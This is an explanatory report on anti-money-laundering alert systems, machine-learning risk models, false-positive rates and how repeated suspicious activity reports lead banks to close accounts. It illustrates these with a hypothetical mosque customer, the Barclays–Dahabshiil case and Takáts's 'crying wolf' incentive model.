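The documents make crime a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. Counting sheets show how much money was in the boxes but not who put it there. Some findings would rightly worry a reviewer, such as cash deposits at several branches on one day, a single company behind most of the £25,000, or a private individual's name on the clinic's account. Checking for these takes time. In a survey by the research firm Liminal, *The State of AML Compliance in 2026* (2026), 53% of respondents spent an hour or more on each alert and a quarter spent at least four. At those rates, staff could need anywhere from five hours to twenty or more to review Larkfield's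 five alerts and establish that a mosque collects money in Ramadan and gives some of it away.

### Models that rank accounts and read networks

A rule uses one or two facts, whereas a machine-learning model combines hundreds into a score. The model is usually trained on past cases that the bank has labelled, and it estimates the probability that a new transaction or account should be reported.

Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, built such a model with DNB, Norway's largest bank. For each transaction, it used about 1,100 numbers covering both parties' backgrounds (including nationality, age group and industry), their last two months of transactions, and the outcome of any earlier alerts about them. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it.

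Investigators usually review accounts rather than single payments, so other models rank accounts. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) describes each transaction by up to 50 features, including whether the payee is new, how the amount compares with the customer's earlier ones and how soon the money left after arriving. Many models average an account's transactions before scoring it, which can hide two criminal transfers among hundreds of ordinary ones. TRACK instead keeps the strongest signal on each of its internal measures. That is sensible for catching criminals, but it also means that Larkfield's payment to Port Sudan, a large sum sent to a new payee soon after the money arrived, could dominate the score for that period however many gas bills the mosque paid around it.

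Network models add information about who deals with whom. McKinsey's *Network analytics and the fight against money laundering* describes linking customers through transfers, joint accounts, shared addresses or use of the same cash machine, then comparing the resulting groups with known laundering methods. One such method is smurfing, in which several people pay small sums into accounts that pass on the total. Larkfield's July appeal produces nearly the same pattern, with hundreds of small payments going into one account and a single large payment going abroad. A model that used only the amounts and links could barely distinguish the two.

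Some models also measure how close an account is to others that the bank considers criminal. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 500,000 flagged transactions at an unnamed bank, in which adding this distance improved detection. A mosque with a thousand donors is more likely than a cricket club with forty members to be one step away from someone the bank has reported. The bank also sees only payments to or from its own customers, so it might not be able to tell that dozens of other charities, with accounts elsewhere, support the same clinic.

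### How many alerts are false

Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% of anti-money laundering (AML) alarms can be false positives, citing a McKinsey article on network analytics, which they date to 2019. The article gives the figure in a single sentence, with no data, method or source. The figure covers customer ratings as well as transaction monitoring, so it is not a figure for alarms alone. McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* puts the share of false monitoring alerts at more than 90% for most banks. Gerlings and Constantiou cite an estimate of 95–98%, and Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, takes 90–95% from a report by the accounting firm PwC.

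The 98% figure is therefore a consultancy's impression that scholars later cited. Counts from banks nonetheless suggest that the true figure is close to it. The banks in the Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4%. In DNB's data, the bank reported 750 of 16,942 flagged transactions, or 4.4%. In another American data set that Jensen and Iosifidis describe, the bank reported 34 of 6,113 alarms, or 0.6%. These counts also have weaknesses. The Institute wants the rules to change, and a bank may merge several alerts into one report, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to a report.

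Figures from 2025 and 2026 differ more widely. In Liminal's survey a quarter of banks had false positive rates above 40%, so most were at or below that level. This is hard to reconcile with 95% unless the respondents counted something else, perhaps only the alerts that remain after a first review. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for finding money mules (people who let criminals move money through their accounts), reports that 61% of the old rules' alerts were correct. Mule accounts are a narrower target than laundering in general, so a higher share of correct alerts is unsurprising. The best-supported conclusion is that, in the broad monitoring systems with published counts, well over nine alerts in ten end without a report.

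Customers may misread these percentages, which describe alerts rather than customers. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money, and its software flags 2,500 customers, including 50 of the launderers. Precision is 50/2,500, or 2%, so 98% of alerts are wrong. The false positive rate is 2,450/99,900, or about 2.5%, so a legitimate customer has roughly a one in forty chance of being flagged. Because crime is rare among customers, even fairly good software produces mostly false alerts.

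The accuracy of alerts also depends on what counts as a correct one. Banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement told the Institute that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports led to one. Multiplying the two 4% figures suggests that about one alert in 600 prompted law enforcement to contact the bank. That understates how useful the reports are, since investigators can search them without contacting the bank. In the US government's 2024 fiscal year, between 16% and 40% of FBI investigations, depending on the crime, had links to these reports or to reports of large cash transactions, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a trade magazine for American bankers. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes the reporting law, complains that the Treasury still does not publish all the data needed to judge the law.

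### Learning from old reports

Banks have almost no confirmed examples of crime to train a model on, because they rarely find out whether a customer they suspected was guilty. Jullum and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict whether DNB's investigators would report a transaction. They argue that this is the right target because a bank's legal duty is to report suspicion, not to establish guilt. However, a model trained this way can't identify crime any better than the investigators did.

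Investigators get little help in improving. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that American agencies gave banks feedback on the usefulness of their reports, but not regularly or broadly. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) compared staff judgements with court outcomes and found that experienced staff did no better than novices, according to a summary in *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026).

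Goldar and colleagues trained models on insurance claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, and were unusually open about how they labelled the data. Their laundering class consisted of 148 claims that Fremtind had refused and reported to the authorities. Court records showed no prosecution for money laundering in any of them. In one case, a damaged sports car carried the electronic identity of a vehicle on an international list of stolen cars. In another, a customer claimed for goods that seemed too expensive for the household's income, and the investigator thought it unnecessary to ask for bank statements. The models were trained to treat both claims as laundering.

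The examples labelled innocent are no more reliable. Nobody had investigated Fremtind's 2.5 million "legitimate" claims, and DNB's normal transactions were a random sample of those that had raised no alert. Researchers defend this practice by pointing out that a random transaction is almost certainly legitimate, but crimes mislabelled as legitimate will be more common among customers whom the bank seldom checks, because that is where it misses crime.

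Training a model on past reports can preserve an old bias. Suppose a bank has 1,000 mosques and 1,000 sports clubs as customers, and 10 of each launder money. Its old rules send 400 mosques and 100 clubs to reviewers. If the rules pick no better than chance within each group, and reviewers recognise every launderer they see, they will report four mosques and one club. A model trained on those reports, with all other customers labelled innocent, will rate mosques as four times riskier than clubs. If the bank then divides the next 500 reviews in proportion to that risk, it will again review 400 mosques and 100 clubs and find four launderers and one. Each year's results will seem to confirm the model, although the two groups launder money at the same rate. Defensive reporting would add mainly mosques to the list of reported customers, since reviewers see more of them.

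Deleting the word "mosque" from the data would not solve the problem, because cash, new payees abroad and a yearly surge whose date changes would still identify most mosques. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of international students, whose new accounts and foreign transfers match several official warning signs at once.

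Multerer and colleagues then ran an experiment on synthetic data, giving three models the country of each account and a measure of its activity. One network model's F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.42, and country itself, apart from behaviour, affected who was flagged more in this model than in the other two. The most accurate model improved only from 0.56 to 0.58 and made little use of country. A bank may therefore be able to flag accounts accurately without relying on where customers come from, though this result comes from a simulation whose country patterns are artificial.

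Labels can also spread from one account to another. In Lim and colleagues' data, one flagged transfer marks the accounts at both ends, though they point out that this does not make both owners culpable. *AMLgentex* (2025), a tool for generating artificial bank data, lets researchers deliberately add this kind of error, along with missed launderers and wrongly reported customers, to measure how much the errors impair detection.

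Training on reviewers' decisions can also correct the old rules. Jullum and colleagues found that their model worked better when its legitimate examples included alerts that reviewers had dismissed. If reviewers at Larkfield's bank clear the Ramadan alerts every spring, a model trained on their decisions can learn that such surges are harmless, while an unchanged rule would keep flagging them. Whether the model corrects the old rules or copies them therefore depends on what reviewers do with the alerts. A bank can also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged customers, so that the labels cover people the rules miss. The strength of the cycle in practice is unknown because banks rarely publish alerts and reports by type of customer.

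### What models have improved in practice

Vendors make the boldest claims. Sanction Scanner, which sells transaction monitoring software, uses the title of *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* to advertise a way to cut false positives by 70–80%. Any bank can cut false positives by that much by raising its thresholds, but it will then miss more crime.

Tests on synthetic data are easier to check, because anyone can repeat them and the right answers are known. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes a network method for which about 70% of flagged accounts were actually laundering money, for most of the patterns tested. About 89% of the alerts from Nahimana and Gaba's best single model were correct, but it found only 64 laundering transactions in a test set that probably held some 1,400. They warn against treating their result as a forecast for a real system, because simulated data do not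 include the missing records, wrong labels and changing tactics that banks face.

Tests on real past data come closer to actual use. DNB's model was trained on transactions up to June 2016 and tested on those from the next six months. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports 51% fewer manual reviews, with 80% of suspicious cases found. DNB's investigators had found all the suspicious cases through the old alerts, so the test could show how many of them the model missed, but not whether it would find crimes that the old system had overlooked. Fremtind's best model placed nearly two-thirds of the reported claims among the 2–6% that it ranked as most suspicious. Employees of DNB and Fremtind helped write the two papers.

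There is less evidence from live use. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* ran for one month with three analysts, and the share of useful alerts rose from 61% to over 89%. The system's builders reported this figure themselves, and it leaves out mules who raised no alert. A language model in the system writes an explanation of each alert, and the analysts liked that it drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they did not usually monitor. This could help or harm a customer like Larkfield, depending on whether the explanation mentions Ramadan.

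Gerlings and Constantiou come closest to an outside view, although one of them worked alongside the bank's staff for the study. The bank kept its rules and added a model that scored the resulting alerts from 1 to 100. In one trial, the software automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%, and a separate team checked the closed alerts. The bank used the model only on alerts from its simpler rules. Under a similar arrangement, investigators might never see an alert about Larkfield's Ramadan surge, but they would probably still see one about the payment to Port Sudan.

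## How repeated alerts lead to a closed account

An alert usually causes a customer no more than a delay. Larkfield's five alerts in a year threaten its account only if staff file suspicious activity reports on some of them and the bank then treats those reports as a reason to close the account.

### From alert to report

The fullest public description of these steps is in the manual that American bank examiners use, which comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the body through which US banking regulators coordinate their work. According to its chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which covers the Bank Secrecy Act, large banks may give each step to a separate department, while one or two employees at a small bank may do several.

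Software usually starts the process by flagging an account without human involvement, though a branch employee or a police inquiry can also start it. At some banks, the software also closes the alerts it scores lowest. The rest go to an analyst, who opens a case file. The analyst can review the account history and due diligence file and search the news and subscription databases. The manual's examples of research tools do not include calling the customer.

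An American bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more that is out of character for the customer if, after examining the available facts, it "knows of no reasonable explanation". Larkfield's treasurer could explain in a two-minute call that the cash came from Ramadan collections and that the insurer limits how much the mosque can keep overnight. If nobody calls, the bank has no explanation on file, which gives it grounds for a report.

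Banks often say that the ban on tipping off prevents them from asking customers about their payments. On 2 September 2026, the federal banking agencies and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. It lists messages that would not normally breach secrecy, including questions about the purpose of a payment, the source of the money and who will receive it. The statement interprets existing law, so American banks could have asked these questions all along. Britain has its own tipping-off offence, but carefully worded, ordinary due diligence questions do not breach that either.

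The analyst's findings and recommendation usually go to a person or committee that makes the final decision and may see little beyond what the analyst wrote. The manual calls the decision whether to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has 30 days to file, starting when staff conclude that the activity is suspicious, which may be some time after the alert.

### Closing after a set number of reports

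If the activity continues, the bank may report it again. FinCEN has suggested since 2000 that banks do this about every 90 days. FinCEN and the federal banking agencies' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) gives a timetable for banks that follow the suggestion. The first report is due by day 30, the 90-day period ends on day 120, and the second report is due by day 150.

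If Larkfield banked in the United States and an analyst concluded on 1 April that its Ramadan deposits looked like structuring, the first report would be due on 1 May. The 90 days would run to 30 July, covering the July appeal and the payment to Port Sudan. The bank would have filed its second report by 29 August, although the mosque had done nothing wrong.

Some banks then close the account automatically. Reimann (2022), a former chief compliance officer of Citibank, gives closure after two reports as an example of such a rule in *AML and UDAAP*. Reimann illustrates the result with an invented customer, Tom, who has banked at the same place for 25 years. Tom once lent money to his step-brother, who has since been convicted of fraud. A news story about the conviction raises an alert, a reviewer finds the old loan, and the bank marks Tom as high risk. Without asking him about the loan, the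 bank gives him 30 days' notice, saying his accounts no longer fit its strategy. The branch manager, who has known him for years, says the decision is out of his hands, and the bank answers Tom's complaint with a form letter repeating its explanation.

Reimann thinks that blanket closure rules have probably satisfied examiners for years, though he does not name a bank with a two-report rule. Under such a rule, software can end the relationship without anyone looking at the customer again. The FFIEC's manual, by contrast, tells banks to have senior management and legal staff review accounts with repeat reports, and to set criteria for whether and when to close them. A fixed count is a criterion, but it leaves the reviewers with nothing to decide. JPMorgan Chase, which has 80 million retail customers, describes a more careful process. In The New York Times' *Why banks are suddenly closing down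 customer accounts* (2023), its spokesman said that accounts close "only after appropriate review and consideration of the facts" and that the vast majority of closures are correct, but nobody outside the bank can check this.

The Bank Policy Institute's *The Truth About Account Closures* (2024) says that examiners generally expect a bank to close an account after several suspicious activity reports. *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, agrees that repeat reports often created this expectation, and says it may have led banks to close the accounts of restaurants, convenience stores and hairdressers. Both present the banks' side. The written rules are milder. The FFIEC checklist has examiners check whether a bank has procedures for "considering" closure after continuous suspicious activity, and guidance from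 2021 confirms that no number of reports obliges a bank to close an account. However, examinations are confidential, so it is hard to know what examiners tell banks.

The 2025 answers should reduce the number of repeat reports. They confirm that a bank need not separately review a customer after filing a report, and that cash deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. A bank that applied the second answer might never have filed the first report on Larkfield.

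Closing accounts after a set number of reports is hardest on the customers whom the software flags most often. Suppose a bank closes any account after its second report, however old the first, and reports 4% of alerts, the overall share in the Institute's 2017 survey. The Larkfield mosque, with five alerts a year, has 50 in ten years. If each alert has the same independent chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least two reports is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.04 × 0.96⁴⁹), or about 60%. For a sports club with one alert every two years, it is about 1.5%. The 4% includes reports on real criminals, so the rate for an innocent mosque should be lower. At 1%, the chances are about 9% and 0.1%, so the mosque is still about 90 times as likely to lose its account. If the bank counted only reports filed within twelve months of each other, the mosque's chance would fall from 9% to about 2%.

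### Who approves the closure

When people decide whether to close an account, they may have little guidance. In 2023 NatWest Group, which owns the private bank Coutts, hired the law firm Travers Smith to examine closures there after a public row over the account of the politician Nigel Farage. NatWest Group's *Travers Smith Phase 2* covers 84 accounts that Coutts closed for reasons including financial crime and how little the bank earned from the customer. A private banker could decide with a managing director's approval, and other cases went to a triage group or a reputational risk committee. The lawyers found no evidence of discrimination and thought the decisions generally followed the bank's policies. But the private bankers and the triage group had little written guidance, so similar customers might be treated differently. In over half the cases, the closure letter or the way the bank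 told the customer had material faults.

Coutts gives each of its wealthy clients a personal banker, and a mosque at a high-street bank is unlikely to get more attention. The American Banker opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* argues that banks treat the accounts of retail money mules and similar high-risk customers as expendable, because most of the activity in them consists of suspicious transfers. A rich client's questionable payments are harder to spot among a much larger volume of legitimate ones.

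### Choices short of closure

The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on effective ML/TF risk management and access to financial services* (2023) require European Union banks to consider alternatives before they refuse or drop a customer over money-laundering risk. A bank's policies must list these alternatives. According to Vixio's *EU Banking Watchdog Attempts To Solve Continent's De-Risking Problem*, the list must include at least changing how closely the bank monitors the account and, where national law allows, limiting particular products or services. The guidelines do not bind British or American banks, but those banks have the same options.

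| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | The activity probably has an innocent explanation that papers can support | Volunteers may be unable to supply what the bank asks for |
| Limit countries or amounts | The concern is about one route or payee, and the rest of the account is ordinary | It can defeat the purpose of a charity that works only in that country |
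| Charge for extra checks | The bank believes the customer but loses money on the account | A fee pays for the checks but does not make a payment safer |
| Rely on shared due diligence | Several banks need the same facts about the same customer | Each bank remains legally responsible for its own decision |
| Move the customer to a specialist bank | The bank does not understand the sector or the country | Few such banks exist, and many customers then depend on one |

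Requests for documents work only if the customer can meet them. Charities repeatedly told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British banks, that banks wanted all signatories to come to a branch together whenever one of them changed. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) also reports difficulties for banks, including a charity with more than 100 trustees. British law requires a bank to end the relationship if it cannot complete its due diligence, so an impractical request can force it to close the account.

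Account limits would suit Larkfield better than closure. The bank could keep processing the collections and the gas bill and hold only the payments to Port Sudan until the clinic's registration arrives. Limits would not suit Aldermoor, which exists to pay people in Yemen. Limits can also protect a customer during a dispute. Reimann suggests that while a complaint about a closure is pending, a bank could restrict deposits but let the customer withdraw cash and pay utility bills.

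A fee makes most sense when the bank's main objection to a customer is cost. If Larkfield's alerts take between 5 and 20 hours of staff time a year, at an assumed £40 an hour, they cost the bank £200 to £800. The mosque might well prefer paying that to losing its account, but few banks offer that choice. In BankersOnline's *Structuring Customer*, a forum discussion among compliance staff, one contributor wrote that 95% of the customers their bank had reported were unprofitable anyway. Travers Smith recommended that Coutts consider when to give unprofitable clients a chance to bring in more income before deciding to close their accounts, and whether it could offer them an ordinary NatWest account instead.

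A bank is right to close an account when it has good evidence that money is going somewhere unlawful, or when the customer lies or refuses to answer reasonable questions. Even then, the police may want the account kept open so that they can watch it. Under the American manual, the bank should get such a request in writing, but the decision remains the bank's.

### Barclays and Dahabshiil

A bank that closes one account has, at least in principle, reviewed that customer. But if it stops serving a whole line of business, no document from one customer would change the outcome. This can happen without a written policy. Several British firms told the FCA that they would in theory accept adult entertainment businesses, yet the regulator saw some of them refuse such businesses or close their accounts, usually citing financial crime or reputation in each case.

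Barclays was open about its decision to reduce its exposure to money service businesses, the legal category that includes remittance businesses, and especially to those sending money to Somalia. It made the decision after an internal review in late 2012 and early 2013, according to Mondaq (2014). In May 2013 it gave notice to Dahabshiil, one of the largest remittance businesses serving Africa. According to International Business Times' *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to Keep Money Flowing to Somalia*, around 100,000 Somalis in Britain used the firm.

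English law gave companies no general right to a bank account, so Dahabshiil sued under competition law, claiming that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) reports that on 5 November 2013 Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep serving the firm until a trial or further order. He found a serious question to be tried over whether Barclays was dominant. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* (2013) adds that it was unclear whether the bank could show that its withdrawal was justified and proportionate. International Business Times reported that the judge had called the bank's decision unfair, but an interim order does not settle that. The companies settled in April 2014 without a trial, and Dahabshiil moved to other banking arrangements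 under the settlement. The lawsuit gained the firm time but did not establish whether a bank may drop a whole class of customers in this way.

Somalia had hardly any banks that could receive a foreign transfer, and by most estimates migrants sent home more than a billion dollars a year, more than the country received in aid. The Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, called the closure "unwarranted, unnecessary and a threat" to people in need. The injunction kept the money moving, so the case does not show how much harm a sudden stop would have done.

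American remittance businesses that sent money to Somalia showed the risk of relying on a specialist bank. Merchants Bank of California had come to handle most of these transfers. When it closed the businesses' accounts in February 2015, they had few other banks to turn to, and some flew cash to Dubai. This was a setback for the authorities because cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer.

### Safer corridors

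Governments have since tried to make particular routes, or corridors, safe enough for banks to accept. In October 2013 Britain announced a UK–Somalia "safer corridor" pilot, developed with the World Bank. The pilot treated collecting the money in Britain, moving it between the countries and paying it out in Somalia as separate stages, and aimed to improve the checks at each. Better checks give a bank more reason to accept a remittance business, but the pilot did not oblige any bank to do so.

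Since 2017 the state-owned Tonga Development Bank has sold transfers as vouchers to Tongans in New Zealand, who pay from their own bank accounts there. This means no small remittance firm has to find a bank willing to take its cash. But the scheme excludes senders without bank accounts, and it depends on a trusted bank in the receiving country, which Somalia lacked in 2013.

In 2014 the United States tried to reduce duplicate supervision of remittance businesses by passing the Money Remittances Improvement Act, which lets federal supervisors rely on state examinations. A bank must still judge for itself whether to accept such a business as a customer.

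### New American rules for remittance businesses

New American rules added to these firms' burdens in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money service businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $200 or more, instead of those above $10,000. Some firms sued and won court orders that shielded them, and in September FinCEN renewed the measure with a threshold of $1,000. Since January 2026 the firms have also had to collect a 1% federal tax on remittances that senders pay for in cash or by money order.

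On 9 January 2026 the Treasury announced investigations of four money service businesses in Minnesota, a local reporting order and an alert to banks about fraud against federal child nutrition programmes, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN actions in Minnesota reflect shifting approach to enforcement* (2026). Officials presented the measures as a response to "rampant fraud" in the state's large Somali community, according to *FinCEN Imposes GTO on Twin Cities, IRS Investigates Local Financial Institutions* (2026). The order requires banks and money transmitters in the two counties around Minneapolis and St Paul to report international transfers of $3,000 or more. The current version runs from 11 August 2026 to 6 February 2027, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

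In February 2026 FinCEN eased the order for banks, but not for money transmitters (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Banks no longer have to report transfers by certain customers whom FinCEN considers a lower risk for benefits fraud. These are mainly regulated financial firms, government bodies and listed companies, so a mosque in Minneapolis that sends $5,000 to a clinic abroad still appears in the reports.

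These measures make a remittance business more expensive for a bank to serve, though none of them requires the bank to close its account. A family's transfer of a few hundred dollars falls below the Minnesota threshold, but the combined payment that the business sends to its agent abroad would usually exceed it, so the bank would have to report it.

### What the bank's records show

A customer usually sees only the closure letter, and many letters are alike. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Debanking complaints analysis*, a Bank of America customer in South Carolina describes receiving seven letters that closed ten accounts without giving a reason. The phone line played a recording saying that the decision was final. A bank may use one template for many different decisions, so identical letters do not prove that nobody considered the cases separately, and the bank's internal file is better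 evidence.

Banks' records of these decisions are often poor too. The FCA found that many British firms had recorded large numbers of refusals and closures under "other". Several changed their stated reasons after checking files by hand, and some files were missing or too brief to explain the decision. Categories differ from bank to bank. The Treasury Committee's *New debanking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed* reports that Barclays sorted its closures of business accounts under six headings and TSB under two. Only three banks gave "risk appetite" as a reason, for 4,214 closures, but others may have counted such cases under another heading. In Butler's *Debanking in the digital age* (2025), a senior lawyer at US Bank advises banks to "always separate financial crime risk from other risks". Otherwise, an account closed because of the cost of checks can look in the bank's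 records like one closed over suspected crime.

One of TSB's two headings covered businesses that had failed verification or had not replied to the bank. A customer can be placed under that heading without ever having received the bank's question. If Larkfield's file gives "no response" as the reason, it should also contain the message, the date and the address. The bank may have written to a treasurer who left office at the last election, or a case system may have marked an unsent request as sent.

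A bank's records can suggest that nobody read a customer's answer. The treasurer's counting sheets may be in the document system with no note from an analyst, or the closure decision may be dated before the deadline for the reply. The bank may also have asked for the same papers again after receiving them, or its decision may repeat the wording of the original alert and mention nothing the customer sent.

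Dozens of closures with the same date, reason and approver suggest that the bank decided on them together. That decision may be recorded in a strategy paper, as with Barclays's internal review, and the individual files will not contain the explanation. Many banks could not tell the FCA how many customers in a given sector had lost accounts, so a bank could close most of its mosques' accounts without this appearing in its routine reports.

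## What banks are rewarded for, and what the rules are meant to achieve

A bank could close the accounts of most of its mosque customers even if no one there disliked mosques. This can happen when analysts, managers and examiners each do what their jobs reward, because what banks are rewarded for differs from what the law is meant to achieve.

### How a closure meets the target

Nobody can directly observe how much AML rules reduce crime and terrorism, since a launderer who gives up or goes elsewhere leaves no record at the bank. University of Colorado Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026) describes economist Alessandro Peri's work on how international rules against laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold in another. Banks in the first region would then have good figures even though the laundering had only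 moved.

Regulators and managers rely on what they can count, such as alerts cleared on time, suspicious activity reports filed, complete customer files and failures that led to a penalty. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, criticising supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

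A bank may be fined heavily if it keeps a customer who turns out to be a launderer, but if it closes an honest charity's account, it loses only a little fee income and may have to answer a complaint. The charity and the people who were waiting for its money bear the other losses, which compliance reports leave out.

Closing a charity's account also improves every one of the bank's measures. The alerts stop, the file needs no more reviews, and no regulator can fine the bank for payments it no longer carries. But these measures are a proxy for reducing crime, and whether closure does that depends on what the charity does next. If it starts sending cash, as some American remittance businesses did in 2015, the authorities can see less than before, and crime may become harder to prevent.

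The measures still have some use. Regulators usually impose fines after finding genuine failures, so fines partly reflect what the rules are meant to achieve, and a bank that counted nothing would probably catch fewer criminals. But the measures record failures to catch criminals and leave out legitimate customers who wrongly lose their accounts.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Takáts (2006) modelled part of this argument mathematically in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, named after the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. The model has one bank, one government and one payment, which has a small chance of being laundering. The bank can spend money to check the payment, which gives an imperfect signal, and can then spend more to file a report. The government decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it prosecutes a payment that the bank did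 not report.

The result depends on five assumptions:

- A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported.
- The government fines missed cases and never fines unnecessary reports.
- The bank is never certain, so any payment might turn out to be laundering.
- The bank has two jobs, checking every payment and reporting the suspicious ones, and the fine has to motivate both.
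- Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time, so it cannot defend itself by proving that a payment looked innocent.

Under these conditions, a bank reports an innocent-looking payment whenever filing a report costs less than the expected fine for not filing one. The expected fine is the chance that the payment is laundering, times the chance that the government finds out without a report, times the size of the fine.

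This example puts invented figures through Takáts's formulas. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 payments are laundering, the bank's signal is right 80% of the time, checking a payment costs £1 and filing a report costs £50. The bank then marks 206 of every 1,000 payments as suspicious, of which 8 are laundering. If the government chooses its effort sensibly, it uncovers the truth about half the reported payments and about 3% of the rest.

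| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 payments | Launderers prosecuted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | 0 | About 1.3 |
| £44,000 to £610,000 | Checks all payments and reports the suspicious ones | 206 | About 4 |
| Above £610,000 | Checks all payments and reports every one | 1,000 | About 1.3 |

In the bottom row, the reports carry no information. The government spreads its effort thinly over every payment, as it would with no reports at all, but the bank has now spent money on checking and filing. Takáts calls the rise and fall of prosecutions an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that a high enough tax rate brings in less revenue. He also concludes, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so a case the bank missed is more likely to come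 to light, and the same fine deters the bank more.

As evidence, Takáts cites American figures from the years around the Patriot Act of 2001. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's penalties for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed at around 8% of GDP. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

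The figures are consistent with the model but do not prove it. The decline in prosecutions began before FinCEN levied its first such fine in 2002. The figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so a report that helped to convict a drug trafficker might not appear in them. Takáts calls the evidence "scattered" and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

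Later evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took further action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. An inspection is a milder pressure than an enormous fine, so the Italian banks may simply have been on the rising part of Takáts's curve. The assumption that the government sees only whether a report exists is also less realistic now that investigators search the text of millions of reports by computer, and an extra report does less harm in a searchable database than in a pile of paper.

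The model also leaves out the customer. The bank earns nothing from the payment and cannot refuse it, so it can respond to the threat of a heavy fine only by reporting more. A real bank can also close the account, and that affects which of Takáts's remedies would help a charity. He suggests lower fines, and a "safe harbour" in which supervisors promise for some period not to fine banks that report well. Either would make a customer like Aldermoor less worrying to keep. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, perhaps returning the money to the industry as a whole, so that they file only reports worth reading. If banks can close accounts, the fee would also make customers who tend to attract reports more expensive to keep. Larkfield, with its five alerts a year, could end up worse off.

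### An account that loses money

The same reasoning applies to a single account. Suppose a relief charity's account brings its bank £300 a year in fees and interest. The software raises six alerts, and each costs £40 to review. Due diligence on trustees, partners and countries costs £500. The bank also thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a £50 million fine, an expected cost of £500. All these figures are invented, and the last is the least certain.

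| | As it stands | No alerts | No alerts, and a fine one-tenth as likely | As before, and due diligence at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £300 | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Alert reviews | −£240 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Due diligence | −£500 | −£500 | −£500 | −£250 |
| Expected fine | −£500 | −£500 | −£50 | −£50 |
| Result for the bank | −£940 | −£700 | −£250 | £0 |

The bank loses £940 a year on the charity's account. Software that never raised a false alert about the charity would reduce the loss to £700. That would spare the charity delays, but the bank would still save money by closing the account. More accurate software might also lower the chance of a fine by catching real criminals among the bank's other customers, but software that cut alerts by checking less closely would raise that chance.

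The cost of due diligence per customer depends partly on how many such customers a bank has. A bank with a thousand relief charities can spread the cost of training a few specialists and learning how aid reaches Yemen across all of them, while a bank with three must spread nearly the same cost across three accounts. Each closure makes the remaining charities more expensive to serve, which may be one reason banks that start to leave a sector tend to leave it altogether.

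### The banks' reply

Banks can argue that they are behaving reasonably in a position that governments created, since the penalties they face can be large. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the most it has ever imposed on a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It was FinCEN's second action against the firm. Takáts lists older cases, including $50 million for AmSouth Bank over its failure to file reports, and points out that a sanctioned bank must also pay for lawyers and for rebuilding its controls under order, and that its reputation suffers.

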